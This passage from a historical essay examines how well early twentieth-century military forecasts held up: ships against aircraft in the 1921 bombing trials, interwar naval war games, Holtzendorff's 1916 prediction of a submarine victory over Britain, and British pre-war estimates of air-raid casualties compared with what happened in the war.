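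### Moving ships and the losses of December 1941

A bomb dropped from 4,000 feet takes about 16 seconds to fall, ignoring air resistance (√(2 × 4,000 / 32.2) ≈ 15.8). In that time a ship moving at 6 knots travels about 160 feet, and one moving at 28 knots travels about 750 feet, more than the length of the *Ostfriesland*. The bomb-aimer must therefore estimate the ship's speed, and the ship's captain can make the estimate wrong by turning. Yet in press reports from early 1921 that NavSource reproduces, Mitchell claimed that a ship's speed made bombing easier and that anti-aircraft guns hardly mattered.

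The *Iowa* trial could have tested the claim about speed, but Mitchell declined to take part because the bombs were dummies. Navy seaplanes hit her with two of 80 bombs, a hit rate of 2.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for the *Ostfriesland*. Movement explains only part of the difference, since the seaplanes also bombed from twice the height and the *Iowa* was a smaller target. Johnson calculated that 15 of the same bombs would have hit a ship as large as the *Ostfriesland*. Naval Gazing (2019) puts the *Iowa*'s speed at only 6 knots and notes that most of the misses fell around her bow, as if the airmen had overestimated her speed.

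The navy's supporters also relied on artificial trials. Time's *Direct Hits* reports a navy board's argument that aircraft flying high enough to be reasonably safe from gunfire would seldom hit their targets, while bombs dropped from lower down could not pierce modern deck armour. The board also said that explosions alongside posed no serious danger to modern ships. It cited trials at 4,500 feet in which guns had hit cloth targets towed by aeroplanes 75 percent of the time. Unlike attacking aircraft, towed targets do not dodge or threaten the gunners. In February 1925, according to Papers Past's *American Controversy*, the navy's General Board still called the battleship the backbone of the navy.

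High-level bombing did prove inaccurate against ships at sea. At Midway, in June 1942, US Army B-17s dropped about 300 bombs on Japanese ships and hit none, although their crews claimed several hits. Dive-bombers, which dived towards the target and released their bombs at low altitude, wrecked three aircraft carriers within a few minutes in the same battle. Japanese high-level bombers hit the cruisers *Houston* and *Marblehead* in the Flores Sea on 4 February 1942, contrary to what Johnson had heard, which was that no such bomber ever hit an American warship under way.

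On 7 December 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US fleet at anchor in Pearl Harbor and sank four battleships. Three days later about 85 land-based Japanese aircraft attacked the battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* off Malaya. Both ships were moving fast and firing back, but they had no fighter cover. The Japanese launched about 50 torpedoes, at least eight of which hit. They sank both ships and lost three aircraft. The *Repulse* avoided many torpedoes until aircraft attacked it from several directions at once. High-level bombers hit each ship only once.

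Torpedoes did most of this damage, and an armour-piercing bomb blew up the *Arizona* at Pearl Harbor. The 1921 trials had used neither weapon. Mitchell had suggested an attack with live torpedoes, but the planners wanted to study bombs. The planners had also intended to drop armour-piercing bombs on the *Ostfriesland*, but the ship sank first.

Mitchell was therefore right that aircraft could sink a battleship, but it took twenty years and much better aircraft to sink a modern one defending herself at sea. The Joint Board's judgement was sound for the aircraft of 1921. The Board's successors in the navy kept repeating it as aircraft improved, and they relied too much on guns. Johnson thought ships more than 200 miles from shore would be fairly safe until heavy bombers could fly from carriers, and he declined to guess what would happen after that. However, the aircraft that sank the *Prince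 of Wales* flew about 400 miles from bases on land.

### The US Navy's exercises and war games

Between 1923 and 1940 the US Navy held 21 large exercises, known as Fleet Problems, with real ships and aircraft. In January 1929 the carrier *Saratoga* left the main fleet, approached the Panama Canal at night and launched a dawn attack. Umpires ruled that its aircraft had knocked out canal locks. They also ruled that the *Saratoga* had been sunk more than once that same day. Carrier aircraft made surprise attacks on Pearl Harbor in exercises in 1932 and 1938.

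These exercises correctly showed that a carrier could reach such a target undetected, but they could not test whether a sentry or an admiral would be alert on an ordinary Sunday, or whether an enemy would find a way round a technical limit. American officers believed torpedoes dropped by aircraft needed about 75 feet of water, and Pearl Harbor was only about 40 feet deep. But the Japanese fitted wooden fins to their torpedoes to keep them from diving into the mud.

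The Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, played out whole campaigns on paper. Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, argues that these games did much to turn a battleship fleet into one built around carriers. Players handed in tracings of their planned moves, and the staff plotted them on a master chart. If the fleets met, the action could move to a large board, where each turn represented three minutes. Screens hid whatever a commander could not have seen, and the staff measured a ship's damage against the number of 14-inch shells it could survive.

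The games' results depended on the rules. The staff knew how often heavy guns hit in practice and in battle, but not how often a dive-bomber would hit a turning ship under fire. They gave the Japanese side American aircraft because no one in the college knew how Japanese aircraft performed. In some games, small scouting planes wrecked a carrier's flight deck despite its fighters. The game rules also became the basis of the umpires' rules in the fleet's exercises, and experience in the exercises fed back into the game rules. Agreement between a game and an exercise about air attack was therefore weak evidence, because the same assumption could have produced both results.

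Even so, the players learned things that a short exercise could not have shown. In the games, squadrons lost pilots so fast that the navy, unlike the Japanese, set up large training programmes before the war. Bombs put flight decks out of action so often that the navy looked for decks its crews could repair at sea. A 1933 game helped discredit the plan to steam straight to the Philippines, because a damaged fleet would have had no repair base beyond Hawaii. The navy and the Marines then put more work into seizing island bases on the way.

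The college also foresaw Japan's general strategy, which was to wear down the American fleet with submarines, land-based aircraft and night torpedo attacks before a main battle. Japan had good reason to do this because it had nine battleships against fifteen American ones. Under the square law that Lanchester had applied to aircraft, the ratio of fighting strength was 81 to 225. Friedman treats Pearl Harbor as the extreme case of this strategy, since Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack, wanted to destroy at least four battleships.

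### How much of the Pacific war came as a surprise

Admiral Chester Nimitz had studied at the college in the 1920s and commanded the US Pacific Fleet during the war. He later said officers had played the war with Japan in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikazes, the pilots who deliberately crashed into ships. Navy Matters' *War Games* (2013) quotes the remark as proof that gaming is valuable.

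It is too generous. Friedman finds that the games never predicted that carriers would replace battleships as the fleet's main ships. They hardly covered the Solomon Islands, where the Americans fought for much of 1942 and 1943, or a war in the Atlantic and Pacific at once. No game included a large submarine campaign against Japanese trade, although American submarines eventually sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost. The games also gave little insight into how the war might end, because the "Japanese" players were Americans who would make peace once they were beaten.

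The night battles in the Solomons show that war gamers could anticipate a type of battle without predicting its result. Players had fought night cruiser actions in the games, but with far more time to decide than real captains had. They also knew nothing of Japan's long-range oxygen-driven torpedo. In August 1942, Japanese cruisers surprised an Allied force at night off Savo Island, sank four cruisers and killed more than 1,000 men.

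The exception Nimitz allowed, kamikaze attacks, was also a large one. American naval forces in the Pacific suffered almost twice as many casualties in the last seven months of the war as in any comparable earlier period, and kamikazes caused most of the losses of men and ships (U.S. Naval Institute, 1946).

His remark is more accurate as a claim about the roles weapons would play. The games included carrier battles, attrition by submarines and aircraft, and an advance from island to island. But players who try enough possibilities will cover most of what later happens, and much that doesn't. The games would be a strong forecast only if the players had said beforehand which possibilities were likely.

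### Asdic and cautious submarine captains

British officers had great confidence in asdic, now called sonar. An operator sent a pulse of sound through the water and listened for an echo from a submarine. In 1937 the naval staff said that submarines should never again be able to present Britain with the problem of 1917, when they had sunk merchant ships faster than shipyards could replace them.

This confidence rested partly on exercises in which destroyers searched a limited area for a submerged submarine, often by day and in fair weather. Destroyers could not drop live depth charges on their own submarines, so crews practised finding submarines much more realistically than destroying them. In war, a ship lost contact near the end of its approach, when the submarine passed below the sound beam, and the charges then took several seconds to sink. By one count, about 5,200 British depth-charge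 attacks sank about 85 submarines, or about one for every sixty attacks.

German captains also avoided the conditions of the exercises by attacking at night on the surface, where asdic was of little use and a submarine could outrun many escorts. In October 1940 they sank 20 of the 35 merchant ships in convoy SC 7. The Admiralty could have foreseen these tactics, because German submarines had used them in the First World War and Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines in the Second, described them in a 1939 book.

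The British adapted with radar, aircraft and better training, which included a war game. In 1942 Captain Gilbert Roberts and a staff drawn largely from the Women's Royal Naval Service re-created recent convoy battles on a floor in Liverpool. They worked out that submarines were slipping inside the convoys on the surface, and devised a search to catch them as they left. Roberts had reports of what the enemy had done, which the players at Newport had lacked. In May 1943 Germany lost about 40 submarines and withdrew most of the others from the North Atlantic. Asdic contributed a good deal to this defeat once radar and aircraft had forced the submarines to dive.

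American submarine captains, by contrast, learned caution from similar exercises. Pilots could see submarines in the clear water off Hawaii, and destroyers with sonar often found them. A captain who let the other side see his periscope might fail the exercise and damage his career. Many therefore practised firing from about 100 feet down, aiming by sound alone. Captains almost abandoned this method once the war began. Friedman reports that the Royal Navy's tactical school, however, gave points for aggressive decisions even when they turned out badly.

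In 1942 the US Navy replaced roughly three in ten of its submarine captains, many of them for sinking too little shipping. Some captains were too cautious, but the torpedoes were also defective. The standard model ran about ten feet too deep, and its detonators often failed. The navy had seldom fired live torpedoes at real targets before the war, partly to save money. Johnson thought the live attack Mitchell proposed in 1921 might have exposed such failures, though according to a note in the published text, the later warheads were quite different.

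Officers in Australia found the depth fault in June 1942 by firing torpedoes through a fishing net, and the navy had corrected the main detonator faults by the autumn of 1943. American submarines sank about twice as much Japanese merchant tonnage in 1943 as in 1942. New captains probably helped, but so did better torpedoes, more submarines and decoded Japanese messages, so we can't tell from the increase how much the pre-war caution had reduced sinkings.

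## The German calculation that submarines would defeat Britain in five months

No peacetime exercise could show whether submarines would starve a country into making peace, so the German navy tried to calculate the answer. On 22 December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff (1916), chief of the Admiralty Staff, sent Field Marshal Hindenburg a memorandum on unrestricted submarine warfare. He wrote that if the campaign began by 1 February, Britain would have to "sue for peace within five months". His forecast is easier to score than most because it gave a deadline and a monthly tonnage of shipping to be sunk.

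### The arithmetic

Holtzendorff started with a British merchant fleet of about 20 million gross tons (a measure of volume, not weight). He subtracted 8.6 million tons in military service, 0.5 million in coastal trade, 1 million under repair and 2 million working for Britain's allies. This left about 8 million tons, but port records suggested that only 6.75 million were trading with Britain, and he used the lower figure.

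| Item | Gross tons |
|---|---|
| British ships trading with Britain | 6.75 million |
| Ships of Britain's allies | 0.9 million |
| Neutral ships | About 3 million |
| Total serving Britain, by Holtzendorff's rounding | 10.75 million |
| Ships sunk in five months (5 × 600,000) | 3.0 million |
| Neutral ships frightened away (two fifths of 3 million) | 1.2 million |
| Total loss | 4.2 million, or 39 percent |

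In a second English translation, *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* (Holtzendorff, 1916), British traffic falls to 39 percent of its former level. But in the calculation it falls by 39 percent, and both translations then mention the three fifths that would remain.

Holtzendorff made the same calculation for a restricted campaign. Sinking 400,000 tons a month would remove 2 million tons of shipping in five months, or about 18 percent, and he thought Britain would fight on. But he calculated only the shipping losses. He relied on a looser argument about food and panic to conclude that a country able to bear a loss of 18 percent would give in at 39 percent.

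The argument about food relied mainly on wheat. According to Herwig, the navy's experts estimated that Britain used 141,500 tons a week and had enough in sight for twelve and a half weeks. The 1916 harvest had been poor in North America, so they expected Britain to fetch grain from Argentina, India and Australia. The longer voyages would tie up another 720,000 tons of shipping, which Holtzendorff did not include in the 39 percent.

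### The experts and their assumptions

The main authors were Richard Fuss, a banker, Hermann Levy, an economics professor at Heidelberg, and two grain merchants, Hermann Weil and Henry Newman. They took their figures from British newspapers, parliamentary debates, shipping registers and grain-trade papers. Their conclusion was plausible. Broadberry and Vonyó (2025), in *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*, put Britain's pre-war food production at only 35 percent of its needs. Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, recounts that the Russian banker Ivan Bloch predicted in 1899 that England would run out of food after three months without trade.

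The navy had also sought outside support for an earlier version of the study. In February 1916 ten experts from finance, commerce, mining and agriculture answered written questions about an unrestricted campaign. According to *Submarine Warfare* (New Zealand Herald, 1918), all ten said Britain would have to make peace within six months, and a director of the Dresdner Bank thought three months would be enough. Their agreement is weak evidence. Karl Helfferich, then the treasury secretary, later wrote that the navy had chosen the respondents carefully and that their answers contained reservations. The ten also knew more about prices and freight than about what a British government would do in an emergency.

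The five-month deadline also looks suspicious. At the end of 1915, when Germany had about half as many submarines and world harvests were good, the Admiralty Staff had promised victory within six months. A year later, with more submarines and worse harvests, it promised victory in five. Holtzendorff also believed that Germany had to win before August 1917 or face exhaustion. His need for victory by that date probably influenced the calculation, though the match may have been a coincidence.

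Four assumptions mattered as much as the tonnage:

- Britain could not ration food effectively, because it lacked the officials and its people lacked the discipline.
- Nothing could replace wheat.
- Convoys, groups of merchant ships sailing together under escort, would not help. Bad weather, inexperienced captains and crowded ports would hamper them, and they would give submarines more targets.
- The United States might declare war, but its troops, money and ships would make little difference in time.

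### What happened to the tonnage and the food

The campaign began on 1 February 1917. Submarines sank an average of 629,862 tons a month over the first four months and 506,069 over the next two. At those rates, the total for the first five months was about 3.03 million tons sunk, within about 1% of the 3 million forecast.

Britain did not ask for peace. Its imports fell about 16 percent, from 44.3 million tons in 1916 to 37.3 million in 1917. Holtzendorff had forecast something slightly different, which was shipping at the end of five months rather than imports over a whole year. Part of the fall was also deliberate, because the government kept out inessential goods to save shipping space. Average food consumption fell from 3,442 calories a day per "man" (a unit that adjusts for age, sex and work) before the war to 3,320 in 1917.

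### How Britain adapted

Some of the best-known British measures came too late to explain how the country got through the first five months. In 1917 the government gave county officials power to make farmers plough up grassland, which added about a million acres of crops that year and a similar area the next. Herwig credits this policy with 2.3 million tons of extra food, after allowing for the loss of meat. But the 1917 wheat harvest was only about 5 percent larger than the 1916 harvest, and it came after Holtzendorff's deadline. The large harvest came in 1918. National rationing began in July 1918, although the government had been asking people to limit their bread, meat and sugar since February 1917.

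Britain could protect its grain supply at once by giving grain priority on ships. Herwig calculates that four ships could carry the 15,000 tons of grain Britain needed each day, so a large fall in total tonnage would mostly reduce other imports. The Germans also expected British coal mines to close without Scandinavian wood to hold up their tunnels, but Britain postponed house-building and sent the building timber to the mines.

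The assumption about wheat failed because millers could mix in other flours. The resulting "war bread" saved about thirteen weeks' consumption of wheat flour in 1917–18, slightly more than the supply the German experts thought Britain had in sight. The experts had also treated the 1916 American wheat crop of 640 million bushels as normal, but the three previous crops had averaged about 900 million, and 179 million bushels of old wheat were still in store in July 1916.

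Britain also found more ships than Holtzendorff had allowed for. The world's merchant fleet was about twice the size of Britain's, and Britain could requisition neutral ships and German ships stranded in port. Soon after the campaign began, Germany weakened its threat to neutral shipping by agreeing to let the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries go on trading with Britain. Britain concentrated on the short Atlantic route instead of sending more ships to Australia for grain. North America's share of British imports by value rose from 37 percent in 1916 to 49 percent in 1918. Herwig estimates that changes in production and consumption at home eventually freed 6.7 million tons of shipping, more than twice what Holtzendorff expected submarines to sink in five months.

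Convoys began in May 1917 but were not fully under way until the summer, so they contributed little to Britain's survival up to Holtzendorff's deadline but much more after it. World sinkings fell from 881,000 tons in April to under 300,000 by September and stayed near that level. A convoy was about as hard to find in the Atlantic as a single ship, so thirty ships sailing together gave a submarine far fewer chances than thirty sailing alone. A submarine that did find a convoy also had to deal with its escorts.

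Herwig reports that 393 of the 95,000 ships in Atlantic convoys were lost, or about 0.4 percent. Broadberry and Vonyó give a narrower count of 16,693 sailings in homeward and outward convoys. Submarines torpedoed 102 of those ships, or 0.6 percent. The larger total probably includes many short crossings, but the loss rate is very low in both counts. The British Admiralty had doubted the value of convoys too, and the prime minister, David Lloyd George, had to push it to try them.

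Holtzendorff was right that American troops would arrive slowly, and only about 225,000 had landed in France by the end of 1917. But their slow arrival would be harmless to Germany only if Britain gave in within five months, as he had forecast. Britain held out, and by the summer of 1918 Americans were landing at a rate of 10,000 a day. Holtzendorff had also expected the crews of German ships in American ports to disable them, but eighteen of the large ships later carried almost half of the 962,000 soldiers whom the US Navy escorted to France.

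Harrison concludes from both world wars that economies under blockade adapt when one supply is cut off, rather than collapse. Adaptation uses resources and eventually reaches a limit, as it did in Germany by 1918, but an attacker should expect reaching that limit to take years. The German experts had described a modern economy as precision machinery that would break down once thrown into disorder.

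### The critics and why they lost

Several people in Germany identified these weaknesses beforehand, Helfferich most thoroughly. The Spectator (1917) quotes his secret memorandum of 26 February 1916, in which he called the navy's assumption unproved and warned that the consequences could be "more fatal to us" than any injury to England. That quotation was in print before the war ended, but most of what we know about his later arguments comes from memoirs he wrote after the defeat had proved him right, which Gay reprints in translation in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*. Herwig does confirm that he criticised the navy's statistics on three occasions between August and December 1916.

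By his own account, Helfferich told a Reichstag committee in October 1916 that Britain had about 19 million tons of shipping, of which 7 million served the armed forces. He accepted that submarines might cut the other 12 million to 8 million in six to eight months. But before the war, just over 5 million tons of shipping had been enough to supply Germany and carry a good deal of other countries' freight. Britain could also take ships back from military work in an emergency. He warned the committee not to underestimate Britain's tenacity or its ability to organise rationing.

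His point about military shipping greatly changes Holtzendorff's result. Adding the whole British fleet of 20 million tons to the 3.9 million tons of allied and neutral ships gives 23.9 million. A loss of 4.2 million tons is then about 18 percent, the share Holtzendorff believed Britain could bear. Britain could not have released every ship from war work, so the realistic figure was between 18 and 39 percent.

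Helfferich also expected war with the United States, and he doubted that submarines could stop its army from crossing. The Allies protected troopships better than other vessels, so they were able to supply about 400,000 men at Salonika, in Greece, through waters where German submarines operated. In January 1917 he spent a night reworking the navy's 37-page study and telegraphed his objections to the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. He calculated that if Americans ate 10 percent less grain, they could spare 1.7 million tons, three months' supply for Britain. By bringing America into the war, an unrestricted campaign might therefore leave Britain with more grain than a restricted one. American exports of wheat and rye did rise in 1917–18, to almost a million tons above the pre-war level, although the 1917 wheat crop was no better than the 1916 crop.

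He did not foresee everything, since he accepted that the navy's figures for British grain stocks were cautious and argued only that nobody could be certain of victory, not that the campaign would fail.

The sociologist Max Weber also tried to dissuade Reichstag deputies and the Foreign Office in March 1916. Herwig says that Weber, like Helfferich, attacked the navy's technical arguments, and thinks this was part of the opponents' difficulty. They were debating tonnage, coal and wheat with the department that had compiled the figures. The stronger objection was that nobody could tell from tonnage figures when a government would give up.

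Secrecy made the debate more unequal. Helfferich complained that nobody could refute the navy's claims in public without committing treason. According to *Submarine War Prophecy*, a report by the London *Times* correspondent in Amsterdam, the navy's February 1916 study circulated with Helfferich's comments and the study author's reply, but without Helfferich's final answer.

The critics lost mainly because they had less power and no other plan for winning. In October 1916 the Centre Party, whose votes decided most questions in the Reichstag, declared that the chancellor should base his decision on that of the army command. By January the Allied governments had rejected a German peace offer. Hindenburg and his deputy, Ludendorff, said they could not take responsibility for the course of the war unless the campaign began by 1 February. On 9 January the Kaiser approved it, and Bethmann Hollweg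 gave way. Helfferich considered resigning but stayed and agreed to defend the decision in the Reichstag.

### How close the campaign came

Some British leaders thought Holtzendorff was nearly right. In April 1917 Jellicoe, by then First Sea Lord, told the American admiral William Sims that Germany would win unless Britain could stop the losses, and that he could see no way to stop them. Sims published his account of this conversation in 1920, but Jellicoe was just as gloomy in a letter he wrote on 27 April 1917, warning that "disaster is certain to follow" from existing policy. Lloyd George and Churchill later described the campaign as a narrow escape.

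Jellicoe's despair is good evidence of how serious the losses were, but his prediction of defeat had the same flaw as Holtzendorff's. He assumed that losses would continue at the current rate and left out a countermeasure that his own navy was about to adopt.

He was right that Britain could not have borne such losses indefinitely. The tonnage of new ships did not exceed the tonnage sunk until May 1918, even though sinkings were down to around 300,000 tons a month and American shipyards were building quickly. If submarines had kept sinking 600,000 tons a month, the Allied and neutral fleets would have shrunk throughout 1918. The campaign was therefore a danger to Britain over eighteen months or two years, but there is little sign that Britain was close to making peace by the summer of 1917.

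Herwig argues that Germany had too few boats. It had 111 submarines on 1 February 1917, about half the number in Blum's pre-war estimate. On average only 32 were on patrol in the North Sea, the Channel, the Irish Sea and the Atlantic, and just 20 of those were off Britain's west coast. The navy ordered no submarines between September 1915 and May 1916, and none of those it ordered later were ready in time to fight. After the war, Colonel Max Bauer, who had served on Ludendorff's staff, also blamed slow construction. He added that nobody could have anticipated how far Britain would improve its supplies, seize neutral ships and strengthen its defences, though in October 1916 Helfferich had warned about British organisation and spare shipping.

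The shortage of boats helps to explain why Germany lost the campaign, since a larger force might have sunk ships faster than the Allies could adapt. But it does not excuse the forecast, because Holtzendorff had said that sinking 600,000 tons a month would be enough, and Germany's existing boats sank more than that for four months.

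## Forecasts of strategic bombing and British estimates of air-raid casualties

Like Holtzendorff, air strategists between the wars predicted that a new weapon would make a whole country give up, but they expected bombers to do it in days or weeks. The British government put numbers to this idea by estimating air-raid deaths, and because its files survive, we can follow those estimates step by step.

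### Douhet's theory

The Italian officer Giulio Douhet set out the theory most fully. During the First World War he proposed sending 500 aircraft to attack Austrian cities, and a court martial imprisoned him for criticising the army's leaders. *The Command of the Air* (Douhet, 1921) argued that a country needed an air force independent of its army and navy. It would destroy the enemy's aircraft on the ground, then bomb cities and factories until civilians lost the will to continue the war.

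In *The Command of the Air*, Douhet roughly calculated the effect of one bombing unit dropping about 20 tons of explosive, incendiary and gas bombs within 250 metres of a city's centre. Fires would follow the explosions, gas would keep rescuers away, and city life would stop by the next day. He thought an air force of about a thousand machines could destroy fifty areas of that size in a day, which would take 1,000 tons of bombs at 20 tons each. Fifty such areas cover only about 10 square kilometres, so his forecast depended mostly on how people outside them would behave. He expected them to flee at the sight of a single aeroplane, then rise up and demand peace before their army and navy had time to mobilise.

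His evidence for this was thin. He described a funeral in Brescia for air-raid victims, where a mourner mistook a bird for an aeroplane and started a panic. The panic shows that bombing can frighten a crowd, but not that frightened people can make a government surrender.

Douhet had a better argument about defence. An attacker can send his whole force against any one city, so a defender who wants to protect every city needs an equal force at each. Douhet concluded that fighters were a poor investment and anti-aircraft guns "a mere waste of energy and resources". The argument holds only if the defender can't tell where the attackers are going in time to meet them.

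### The British version and Baldwin's remark

British officials formed similar views from the German raids on London in 1917–18. *The Expected Consequences* (1950), a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of Britain's wartime social services, reports that as many as 300,000 people sheltered in Underground stations on one night in February 1918. Perhaps half a dozen slow aircraft had driven them there. In 1924 a government committee on air-raid precautions took this as a sign of weak morale, and concluded that the effect of bombing on morale would be out of all proportion to the physical damage.

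Going underground during a raid is also sensible. *Air-raid casualties in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) finds that people were frightened at first but adapted, and that the raids produced no sustained public campaign to end the war. In October 1917, a Londoner wrote to her brother at the front that she was no longer nervous.

The best-known British forecast came from Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then in the cabinet, who told the House of Commons on 10 November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". In the speech, printed as *A Fear for the Future* (Baldwin, 1932), he argued that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so fighters defending a city would have to search sectors of ten to hundreds of cubic miles, often in cloud. The air up to 20,000 feet above a square with five-mile sides fills about 95 cubic miles. A pilot who can see half a mile in every direction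 can watch about half a cubic mile, or about 1/180 of that volume.

Baldwin was speaking about disarmament and wanted to frighten his listeners into finding a way to control aircraft. He said that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours, and that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) finds that British newspapers of the 1930s did not quote his famous phrase widely, so it is probably better evidence of what politicians believed than of what shaped public opinion.

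His geometry was correct for fighters that had to search by eye. Radar let controllers on the ground direct a fighter to within sight of the bombers, and in the summer of 1940 British fighters shot down so many aircraft on daylight raids that the Germans switched to bombing at night. The phrase was nearly true at night, when British defences shot down only a small share of the bombers in 1940 because fighters still had to find them in the dark over the last few miles.

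Even when most bombers get through, losses add up. If a force loses 5 percent of its aircraft on each raid, a crew has about a 21 percent chance of surviving thirty raids (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). Baldwin and Douhet both focused on the first raids of a war and said little about whether an air force could keep up its raids for months.

### Fifty casualties per ton

In 1924 the Air Staff, the professional heads of the Royal Air Force (RAF), forecast that each ton of bombs would cause 50 casualties, a third of them deaths. They derived the figure of 50 from sixteen German night raids on London, in which an estimated 21 tons of bombs had killed 270 people and injured 818. These 1,088 casualties came to 52 per ton, which the Air Staff rounded to 50.

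Titmuss found several faults in this figure. The official history of the air war later put the tonnage at about 24.5. The casualties included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 caught in a rush for a shelter. Leaving those people out and using the higher tonnage reduces the rate to 38 per ton. More than 40 percent of the casualties came from two raids, and a disaster at a printing works in Long Acre accounted for 123 of them. Titmuss also objected to using a constant rate, since every day of heavy bombing would leave fewer people in the city to be hit.

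The Air Staff could have chosen other figures. German raids had caused 16 casualties per ton of bombs across the whole country, and 121 per ton in two daylight raids on London. Fifty per ton was a reasonable choice for a crowded city at night, but it was based on very few bombs. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments were still using the figure, though they no longer knew where it came from.

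The multiplier stayed the same, but the expected weight of bombs grew. *The Expected Attack*, another chapter of the official history, gives the successive estimates.

| Year | Bombs the Germans or another enemy might drop |
|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons a day on London |
| 1924 | 100 tons on the first day, 75 on the second, then 50 a day |
| 1934 | Up to 150 tons a day |
| 1937 | 644 tons a day by April 1939, with perhaps 3,500 in the first 24 hours |
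| 1939 | 700 tons a day for the first fortnight |

In all of the First World War, Germany dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain. The Air Staff reached its estimate of 644 tons a day by assuming that Germany would have 1,710 bombers able to carry a total of 2,250 tons a day. It subtracted a third for attacks on France, leaving 1,500 tons, and then more than half of that for bad weather, accidents, British defences and raids on German bases.

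In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence considered how much compensation the state might owe to bombed civilians. It assumed a sixty-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At 50 casualties per ton of bombs, those 1.8 million casualties would take 36,000 tons, or 600 tons a day, which is close to the Air Staff's figure. Other departments used the same method. The Ministry of Health calculated that it would need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office expected to run short of timber for coffins and considered burying the dead in lime.

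### The Barcelona figures

Officials raised the multiplier after checking it against bombing in the Spanish Civil War. In March 1938 bombers attacking Barcelona reportedly caused 3,000 casualties with 42 tons of bombs, about 71 per ton. The Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department used a figure of 72 casualties per ton, which it divided arbitrarily into 24 dead, 24 badly injured and 24 slightly injured.

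About six months after first using these figures, the Home Office received data for nearly the whole war. Bombers had dropped 730 tons on Barcelona, killing 3.5 people and injuring 13.7 per ton, or 17.2 casualties per ton in total. This rate proved an excellent forecast for London, but Titmuss could not tell from the files whether everyone who needed it saw it. The March raids had attracted attention because they were unusually deadly, so a rate based on them was subject to selection bias.

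The government estimated property damage in the same way. Air raids between 1914 and 1918 had done £14,250 of damage per ton of bombs on average, but £35,000 per ton in the worst twelve months. A committee chose £35,000 and predicted up to £550 million of damage in three weeks. Choosing a high figure is defensible when the aim is to be safe, but multiplying several high figures produces a total much less likely than any of them. If the casualty rate, the daily tonnage and the length of the attack are each two and a half times too high, the total is nearly sixteen times too high.

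### The estimate compared with the war

The table compares the 1937 estimate with figures from Titmuss's history, including two appendices, *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45* and *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*. The daily averages and the national casualty rate are calculated from those figures.

| | 1937 estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
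| Period | 60 days | The whole war |
| Bombs | 36,000 tons | About 71,000 tons |
| Pace | 600 tons a day | At most 190 a day on average in the second half of 1940 |
| Casualties per ton | 50 | 15–20 in large cities, about 4 for the country as a whole |
| Killed | 600,000 | About 60,000 |
| Injured | 1,200,000 | About 235,000 |

Over the whole war, Germany dropped about twice the estimated tonnage and caused about a sixth of the estimated casualties, so the estimated casualty rate per ton was about twelve times too high. A factor of about three came from the rate for large cities. The remaining factor of about four arose because the estimate counted every ton as falling on a crowded city, while many of the bombs fell on smaller towns, airfields and open country. The true tonnage is uncertain. German claims imply that piloted aircraft dropped about 174,000 tons, and if those claims are right,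 the national rate was below two casualties per ton.

Overestimating the pace of the attack mattered more for strategy. Bombs killed about 13,000 people in Britain in September and October 1940, the two worst months, while the forecast for a similar period was 600,000. Officials had expected nearly 10,000 tons of bombs to fall on London in a fortnight. *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss's chapter comparing the forecasts with events, shows that piloted aircraft dropped less than that on London in the whole war.

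The Air Staff overestimated the number of German bombers, which was about 1,200 in September 1939. They also misjudged German intentions. The German air force spent that month attacking Poland and had made no serious plan to destroy London. When it attacked London a year later, it flew from captured airfields in France and Belgium, much closer than the bases the Air Staff had assumed, but still dropped far fewer bombs than they had predicted.

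Airminded's *The expected holocaust* plots a harsher pre-war forecast against actual deaths and serious injuries. The forecast is based on 3,500 tons of bombs on the first day, 700 tons a day afterwards, and 48 people killed or seriously injured per ton. That gives more than two million casualties in two months, about ten times the total for the whole war, at a rate about a hundred times that of the war's worst month. The historian Brett Holman, who writes Airminded, thinks a sudden mass attack in 1939 might still have been worse than the raids of 1940, because cities coped worst with their first heavy raids and then improved.

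### Homelessness and mental illness

But the forecasters underestimated how many people would lose their homes. According to Titmuss, a ton of high explosive on London destroyed about ten houses, made another twenty-five uninhabitable for a time and slightly damaged eighty. For every civilian killed, thirty-five were bombed out. By June 1941 about 2.25 million people had lost their homes, most of them temporarily.

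Before the war, a government committee expected bombs to destroy at least 500,000 houses in the first year, more than twice as many as they destroyed in the whole war. But it also expected far more bombs than fell. Titmuss concludes that each ton did more damage to houses than anyone had predicted, and that the number of homeless people surprised the authorities. The Ministry of Health issued a million burial forms in April 1939 but did much less to prepare for survivors who would need somewhere to sleep.

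In June 1940 the scientists J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood forecast what 500 bombers would do to Coventry. A government book of 1947 claimed that the raid of November 1940 confirmed their forecast exactly. Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers came and that they dropped half the expected number of bombs. If the damage and casualties did match, each bomb did about twice as much harm as Bernal and Garwood predicted. Their forecast did not mention homelessness.

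Psychiatrists made a larger error. In October 1938 eighteen of them told the Ministry of Health that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's figures, this meant 3 to 4 million cases of panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions within six months. The police had already asked for 17,000 soldiers to help control crowds leaving London.

The psychiatrists had forecast an epidemic that would overwhelm the hospitals, but nothing close to this happened, and the special clinics had few patients. The number of patients understates the harm bombing did to people's minds, because many who slept badly or lived in fear never saw a doctor. Evidence against the forecast had reached the Ministry before the war. In May 1939 Emilio Mira, a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona, reported no marked increase in acute mental illness there and said that hysteria was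 very rare. He was more concerned about injuries from reckless driving.

Hardly anyone forecast the deaths that the war caused indirectly. Titmuss counted about 6,500 more fatal accidents than normal among children and people over 65 in the early war years. Old people fell in the blackout, babies suffocated in crowded beds, and children drowned in water tanks set up for firefighting.

### Were the planners wrong to expect so much?

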